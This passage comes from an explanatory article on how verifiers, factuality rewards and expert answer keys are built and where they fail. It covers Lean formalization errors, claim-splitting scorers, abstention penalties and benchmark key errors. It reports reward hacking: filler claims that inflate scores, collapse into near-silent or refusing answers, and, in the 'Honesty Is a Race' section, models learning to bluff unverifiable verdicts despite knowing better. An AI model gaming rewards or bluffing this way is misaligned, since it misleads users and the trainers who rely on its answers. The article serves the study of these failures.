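  omega
```

The first hypothesis is now that *a* is twice every integer. This is impossible, because *a* would have to equal both 0 and 2. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so the proof only derives the contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but it establishes nothing about even numbers, and the same four lines would also prove that the sum is odd.

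Real benchmarks have contained the same fault. An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included an olympiad question about a repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The Lean translation assumed that no number smaller than *N* is a period. In Lean those numbers include 0, and every word counts as having period 0, so the hypothesis could never hold and the problem was trivial.

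Other faults come from Lean's arithmetic. To avoid undefined expressions, Lean sets 2/0 to 0, and in the natural numbers it also sets 2 − 3 to 0, so a statement can look right on paper but mean something else in Lean. Omissions are just as harmful. One problem asks for a proof that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but its translation left out the condition that the points are distinct. If all the points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the translated statement is false and cannot be proved.

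Ammanamanchi and colleagues used automatic checks to search five widely used benchmarks for such faults. They examined 10,318 problems, counting 13 overlapping versions separately, and got 4,833 warnings. Most warnings concern possible hazards, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, rather than confirmed errors, and a language model dismissed 35% of those on one benchmark as harmless. In 398 cases the checks produced a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, and 199 of these concerned axioms in ProverBench.

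These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, after which one prover solved three of them and another solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and scores fell after people repaired them.

The automatic checks cannot tell whether a statement means the same thing as the original problem. To see whether language models can, Ammanamanchi and colleagues had them look for six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. At that rate, a person still has to read every flagged statement, though newer models may do better. Before that, a developer can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone and try to prove the opposite of the theorem. Neither test requires understanding the problem,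 and success at either one shows that the statement is faulty.

### Translating every answer automatically

Training involves far too many Lean statements for people to read. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for mathematics problems without an answer key. One model translates the problem and a proposed answer into a Lean statement, another checks that the translation is faithful, and a prover then attempts the proof up to 16 times. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the pipeline accepts the answer.

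The researchers tested the pipeline on their training problems, for which they had the right answers. They compared it with a model judge that saw only the problem and the answer.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 correct answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, then Lean | 84.5% | 88.0% | 161 |
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% | 305 |

The pipeline accepted about half as many wrong answers as the judge, but it also missed more correct ones. More than one in seven of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though the kernel had checked a proof for each. Chen, Fu and colleagues trace these errors mainly to the translation and the faithfulness check.

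Their results with fewer attempts fit this explanation. Recall rose from about 30% with one attempt at each proof to nearly 90% with 16, while precision stayed at around 85%. More attempts help the prover find proofs that exist, but they cannot correct a statement that has the wrong meaning.

The comparison also shows that a developer who has an answer key gains little from Lean, because simple rules that compare an answer with the key reach 99% precision in mathematics. The pipeline also proves the answer with its own argument and doesn't check the policy's working. The solution with 8 absent pupils would therefore pass, because its final answer of 6 is correct. Lean can check the policy's reasoning only if the policy writes its proof in Lean.

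### What formal checks have reached

When the policy does write in Lean, the check lets it try many hard problems without an expert having to review the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Without the check, a human referee would have had to read hundreds of plausible but failed proofs to find these successes.

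Open problems can also be mistranslated into formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 with a trivial proof. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the proof appeared.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about number systems called quadratic fields. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in many quadratic fields unique factorization fails, and the class group measures how badly. DeepMind proved that in imaginary quadratic fields, the average number of class group elements whose fifth power is the identity is exactly 2. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for third powers in 1971 but had made little progress on fifth powers.

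An article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced this proof and a second paper with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The two papers total 261 pages. Cogentic, one of the agent systems, also formalized the main theorems of both papers in Lean from beginning to end without adding any axioms, and Lean accepted them. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result can therefore concentrate on checking the statements and the definitions behind them, which are far shorter than the proofs.

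Proofs can also establish properties of software. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and sometimes had to fix a bug before the property held. Such work used to be extremely slow. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

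Each of these proofs holds only within the limits in its statement. For one of the 123 libraries, which is for RISC-V processors, the theorem is that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a fixed size. Someone who plans to use the library with larger inputs has to read the statement to learn that the proof does not cover them.

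## Checking long factual answers claim by claim

A biography or an answer about history may contain 30 separate statements, some true and some false. No answer key covers every good response, and developers can't check one by running code or verifying a proof. So they split the answer into short claims, look for evidence on each one and combine the verdicts into a score. They automate most of this work with language models and search engines, and each step can introduce errors.

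### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, a 2024 system, adapted this method to other topics and searched Google. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searched Google but skipped uncheckable statements, such as advice and opinions.

In all three systems, a language model first splits the answer into claims. For example, the invented sentence "Ada Brook grew up in Leeds, and her 1998 novel won two prizes" contains three claims: Brook grew up in Leeds, she published a novel in 1998, and the novel won two prizes. A bad split can count one fact several times. From one passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Other sentences lose some of their meaning when split. Checking that Chuck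 Norris won a karate championship and that he has a reputation as a martial artist does not show that the win secured the reputation.

Each claim must also make sense on its own, because the checker sees it without the rest of the answer. For example, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't name the actor. SAFE has a model rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones, but Song and colleagues found that it also discarded claims worth checking. VeriScore instead gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

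The system then looks for evidence. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, while VeriScore uses the claim as a search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A source may be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film with various awards for its debut director when it had won only one. Far more often, the sources don't settle the claim. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using only the search results, which supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the other 42% unsettled. One unsettled claim was that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868.

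Next, a model labels each claim. VeriScore has only two labels and counts claims that the evidence doesn't settle as unsupported, so "unsupported" often means that ten snippets did not mention the claim. A labelling model can also rely too much on its memory. When ChatGPT labelled claims from its own biographies without retrieved text, it marked 90% as supported on average, while people checking against Wikipedia marked 58%. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT's figure fell to 65%.

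Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version and reported an error below 2%. That error is the difference between the average automatic and human scores, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Accuracy on single claims matters more for training, and by that measure ChatGPT did better than a smaller model whose averages were often closer to the human ones.

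The last step combines the labels. FActScore divides the number of supported claims *S* by the total *T*, which gives the answer's precision. It leaves out refusals and ignores anything the answer should have mentioned. VeriScore adds a rough measure of recall, based on the number of claims *K* expected from a full answer:

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

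*K* has no true value. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the compared models made, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims.

### How the reward changes the winner

Suppose answer A makes ten claims, nine of them supported, and answer B makes three, all supported. In the last column, answer A also makes ten true but irrelevant claims.

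| Reward | A: 9 of 10 | B: 3 of 3 | A with filler: 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, *S*/*T* | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of supported claims | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| F1 with *K* = 10 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Smoothed precision, *S*/(*T* + 1) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Precision and the all-or-nothing reward score B higher than A, even if B leaves out most of what the user wanted. The other three score A higher. Adding filler raises A's score on every measure except all-or-nothing, because none of these formulas depends on whether a claim answers the question.

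### Adding relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen in early training runs. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model correctly identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed a large number of facts about immigration law. Their reward, first published in August 2025, adds terms for detail and relevance to smoothed precision:

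$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu R$$

Here *R* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

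| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

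Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The paper's main model therefore uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0.

Enough filler can also outweigh the relevance term. With μ at 0.1, answer A scores 0.92 if the judge prefers it, and the padded version scores 0.90 even if the judge does not prefer it. Four more filler claims would put the padded version ahead. These results come entirely from automatic checks, because the researchers could not afford to have people verify the answers.

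### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward that scores the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims. A model compares the answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

An answer can pass even if the documents don't support every claim, which matters a great deal for an all-or-nothing reward. In the sample Song and colleagues labelled, 45% of claims lacked support. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently had a 45% chance of failing, the answer would pass only 0.25% of the time. If claims failed only when contradicted, at a rate of 2.8%, it would pass 75% of the time. But a false claim passes when no retrieved page covers it.

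The argument for this simpler reward is that partial credit is easier to exploit. A policy can raise a continuous score by changing its style or adding safe, general statements, but a binary reward gives nothing for these changes if an error remains. Checking the whole answer at once was also two to four times as fast. The researchers tried three alternatives: converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50% threshold, rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims, and rating the answer's factuality from 0 to 10. All three lowered the general quality of the answers, so making a score binary was not enough by itself.

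The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge rates answers to general requests.

| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge of the answers.

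The method depends on the drift penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the policy earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, and the reward gives the model no reason to answer a question it could decline. The best policy therefore makes wrong answers less likely but keeps the odds of a correct answer relative to "I don't know" as they were in the starting model.

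### Five methods under the same conditions

The papers on factuality training use different models, questions and checks. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods and compared them on one benchmark. One was the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, called FactGRPO in the study. KnowRL and FAITH also score new answers during training, while FLAME and FactAlign learn from stored answers that an automatic check has already scored. Amatya, Setty and colleagues did not include the binary reward.

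None of the five fully matched its published results in its own setup. FLAME improved factuality as reported, but judges preferred its answers to those of the standard pipeline 37.7% of the time, well below the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, but a version retrained without part of the original data lost 2.6 points. FAITH gained 0.33 points of precision instead of the published 1.20.

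KnowRL's released model did reproduce its gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score, the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it declined 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The table shows the results for biographies. A language model flagged irrelevant claims, which receive no credit in the last two columns.

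| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1 with *K* = 20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

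Only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH raised precision on relevant claims because it wrote almost nothing. FactGRPO raised F1 on relevant claims by 0.017, but the gain was no longer significant when *K* was 23 instead of 20. No method significantly improved accuracy on short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18.

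These results do not refute the gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported. The FactGRPO rerun ran for only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained only a small set of added weights, and its reward barely rose. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

The study gives stronger evidence about which answers the rewards favor. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from an early FactGRPO run wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. However, the rerun does not show that training made filler more common. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for FactGRPO and by 1.4 for the untrained model. The falling win rates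 in the original paper are better evidence that a policy learns to add filler.

Format also affected the scores when Amatya and colleagues applied every method's reward to every method's answers. FactGRPO's reward gave higher scores to its own model's answers only because the others lacked the required tags and got −1. KnowRL's factuality check searched Wikipedia by page title, which does not work when the prompt is a question, and KnowRL's long answers became longer and less precise.

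FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to three during supervised training, before reinforcement learning began. The short answers it learned from are therefore a more likely cause than its reward, though the reward also favoured brevity by accepting any answer whose text appeared within the reference answer.

The scores depended more on how the answers were checked than on which method had trained the model. Checking answers against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. Changing *K* moved F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels matched, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low. The relevance filter was correct on only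 55% of the claims it removed, so the study probably overstates the amount of filler.

### Rewarding what the question needs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, reward an answer for covering the points in a rubric specific to the question. Language models wrote the rubrics, which separate required points from optional ones. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. If the answer includes them all, optional points can raise the score by at most 0.2. Irrelevant facts earn nothing. An answer with four of five required points scores 0.64, and one with all five and half of the optional points scores 0.90.

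The table shows how different rewards affected Qwen3-4B. The last column gives its win rate against a fixed model on creative-writing prompts, which were not part of the factual benchmarks.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
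| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding only support made the model say less, and rewarding only coverage made it say more with less support. A second model showed the same trade-off. The combined reward improved all four measures for Qwen3-4B. It is

$$0.5G+0.4C+0.1R$$

where *G* is 1 if every sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, *C* is coverage, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. A fully supported answer therefore gets at least 0.5, and an answer with even one unsupported sentence gets at most 0.5. Answer A still can't beat answer B, however much more it covers. Coverage helps because it ranks answers that share the same value of *G*. At the start of training, 79% of answers had at least one unsupported sentence, and a reward based only on support would have treated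 them all alike.

The support-only reward reduced coverage, whereas the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues kept nearly all the correct claims in biographies. One likely reason is that the support-only reward fails an answer for any unsupported sentence, even if nothing contradicts it. But the two studies used different prompts and checks, so this explanation is untested.

### When a model should decline to answer

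Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

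Some of these errors begin in pretraining, because birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few additional tests for invented facts would not offset the many that reward guessing.

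A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing less attractive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −*c*, and declining 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is better than declining when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The same comparison works for other rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives −1 for declining a question that has an answer and a positive reward for declining one that does not. The table shows the threshold for this and other schemes.

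| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Declines | Answering pays when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *c* = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| *c* = 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions | 1 | 0 | −1 | always pays |

Abstain-R1 can teach a model to recognise questions that have no answer, but it encourages guessing on answerable questions, however little the model knows. KnowRL's threshold of 67% is high for hard questions. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, which used a higher learning rate or skipped a preliminary training stage, the model ended up declining to answer at least 97% of questions.

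A fixed penalty also gives only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. A user who wants ideas may accept answers that are 30% likely to be right, while someone checking a drug dose needs far more certainty. One solution is to have the model state its confidence *q* with each answer, so that users can set their own thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a suitable reward by averaging over all thresholds. A right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

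$$2pq-q^2$$

which is highest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%.

This reward gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for misstated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same two components and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy). The point for correctness is necessary because a model can avoid the confidence penalty completely by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. In an experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the confidence penalty alone reduced accuracy from 9.3% to zero.

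### When training teaches a model to bluff

These thresholds assume a fixed chance of being right, but training changes that chance. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when training rewards one kind of answer without checking it. For example, a model judging whether a program is correct can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. It can also answer "correct", but no finite set of tests can fully confirm that answer, and it is a bluff if the program is buggy.

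Suppose a bluff always earns a reward of *b* and a confirmed bug earns *r*. If a fraction *p* of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed, an attempt earns *pr* on average. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when *pr* is greater than *b*. For example, if 70% of attempts succeed and a bluff earns 1, *r* has to be above about 1.43. A factuality reward that accepts every uncontradicted claim creates a similar incentive, because a claim too obscure for any source to mention passes even if it is wrong.

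Declining works the same way when a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining earns 0, since "I don't know" is then the safe option. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school word problems with a small model that got 70.1% right when it answered. The rule predicts the model will stop answering when *c* is above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With *c* at about 9, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of problems, although it had been able to solve most of them. With *c* at about 3, the model kept answering in the only run.

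That last run survived slightly beyond the predicted limit, possibly because training improved the model's answers before declining took over. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on logic puzzles. In nine matched pairs of runs with *pr*/*b* below 1, they compared a checker that rewarded only valid attempts with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random and had the same average reward at the start. All nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine checked runs stayed honest or became honest again. The checker's rewards had led the model to improve, which raised *p*.

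Giving a much larger reward for the honest answer caused a different problem. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two coding models began to call correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

Changing the reward during training worked better on the harder logic puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs, which raised *p*, and then switched to a reward that also gave credit for bluffs. Throughout three runs, the model gave the honest answer on at least 67% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. For models trained on the second reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47%.

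Models that collapsed into bluffing could still tell puzzles whose conclusion followed from the rules from puzzles whose conclusion did not. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of the model they used on the easier puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

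## Getting answer keys and rubrics from experts

Someone has to write the key that a checker compares answers with. Almost anyone can do this for school arithmetic, but questions in chemistry or cardiology need an expert. Experts may also supply the questions. Where no single answer is correct, they can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet.

Experts write the answer keys and rubrics before training begins. The checker applies the same key to every answer, so if the key is wrong, even a perfect checker rejects every correct answer and rewards any answer that repeats the mistake.

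### From a question to an agreed key

The developer first matches each question to people who work in its subfield. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. On four of them, reviewers chose an area of expertise and could skip up to 15 questions outside it.

At least two experts should then answer each question without seeing the proposed key, each other's work or a model's answer. An expert who has already read a tidy derivation may follow its steps and miss a mistake in them. On two of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, but assigned only one reviewer to each question. On the other four, most questions had two reviewers, but they could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review.

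If the experts' answers match, the key is kept. If they differ, a third expert compares the derivations, preferably without knowing who wrote them. One derivation may contain a mistake, or the question may be flawed. One question in the CritPt benchmark asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula.

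Some questions cannot be repaired. Ansari and colleagues removed one from another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, because it asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed. Experts need explicit permission to withdraw a question, because otherwise they may guess what its author meant.

### Agreement that chance could explain

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two experts reach the same verdict, can be high even when the verdicts carry little information. In this invented example, two experts each mark two sets of 100 proposed answers as correct or wrong. One set is mixed, and in the other nearly every answer looks correct.

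| | Mixed set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts say "correct" | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "wrong" | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if each expert had given out the same proportion of verdicts at random:

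$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the mixed set, each expert accepts half the answers, so $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. In the lopsided set, each accepts 95%, so $p_e$ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa falls just below zero. The experts agree on 90 answers in that set, all of which they accept.

A low kappa on a lopsided set doesn't prove the experts are careless, because ten disputed answers are too few to judge them by. The developer should add more wrong answers to the set and publish the four counts along with kappa.

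### GPQA: testing the questions on two kinds of people

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives its main figures. Other experts in the same field, who had or were pursuing doctorates, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would score 25%, so general ability and a search engine are a poor substitute for the relevant expertise.

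The 65% also shows how uncertain an answer key can be when it comes from one person. When an expert's answer differs from the key, the expert or the key may be wrong, or the question may be badly worded. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A wrong key gets past this filter only if both validators choose the same wrong option as the question's writer. Two people guessing at random would do so one time in 16, but validators would do so more often if the error were a common misconception in their field. The filter also discards sound questions that are too hard for one of the validators.

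### HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. A good reply may take many forms, so physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria covering matters such as accuracy, safety and communication.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about asking the user for missing context, and lowest, at 19.2%, for those about expressing uncertainty.

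The 77.5% agreement between physicians is weaker than it looks because 77.0% of all the verdicts were "met". Two physicians who chose verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 64.6% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36. A judge that marked every criterion as met would match a physician's verdict 77.0% of the time, almost as often as the physicians matched one another. A developer who tests a model judge against these verdicts should therefore separately report how often it is correct on criteria that physicians marked as unmet.

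### Keys that turned out to be wrong

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was for years one of the most widely quoted benchmarks. Students collected its questions from freely available online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors. The corrected sample is called MMLU-Redux.

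The reviewers first asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the key. Three annotators repeated the check on five of the worst subjects, and their agreement on whether a question had an error ranged from a kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had a fault, and about a third had a wrong key. In one key, the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first. So even with an overall error rate of 6.49%, the ranking of models in a single subject can mean very little.

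Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark of 2,500 questions, used experts, but its keys also contain many errors. The research company FutureHouse checked its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the keys and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

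Ríos also blames the exam makers' preference for questions that leading models would fail. This favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If a model solves 80% of the sound questions and never matches a wrong key, it fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only the questions it fails raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. If the model solved 95% of the sound questions, the share would exceed half.

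Ansari and colleagues found even more faults in the exam's physics questions. They reviewed the 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and attributed 86 failures to a faulty question or key, four to the grader and eight to the model. In one key, an arithmetic slip at the end of a correct derivation gave −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative.

The count of 86 is less reliable than it looks. Across the four benchmarks reviewed this way, pairs of reviewers gave the same label to 140 of 196 questions (71%), and a third review settled the rest. For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the published counts imply a kappa of at most about 0.4, because one label was so common that reviewers would often agree by chance. The reviewers had also seen the model's answer, which may have made them more likely to judge the answer key wrong.

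Removing the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the model had already passed 104 of the remaining 116 questions in the run used to choose questions for review, so its score was bound to rise. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter physics questions, gives better evidence because reviewers examined every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

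### When the model may be right

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each problem needed a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Most contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had already solved in a recent paper. The researchers kept problems that models could solve, which avoided the selection effect that favours wrong keys.

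Specialists often write the same formula in different ways, so Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the variables and asked for numerical answers instead. They discovered only after the final runs that the prompts for two problems didn't specify a convention, so they extended the answer key to accept the alternatives that models had used.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected answer matched the model's. The one remaining failure is debatable, because the problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the prompt.

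The specialists rechecked these solutions because a model's answers had differed from them. This procedure can't find a key that has the same error as the model's answer. Shared errors are unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number that has to be calculated, but more likely when the contributor and the model rely on the same mistaken paper. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

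When a model's answer disagrees with the key, the chance that the key is wrong depends on both error rates. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, the model is wrong on 2% of questions, and the errors are independent. Among 1,000 questions, only the key is wrong on 49 and only the model is wrong on 19, so the key is wrong in 72% of these disagreements. If the model is instead wrong on 30% of questions, the key is wrong in only 11% of these disagreements.

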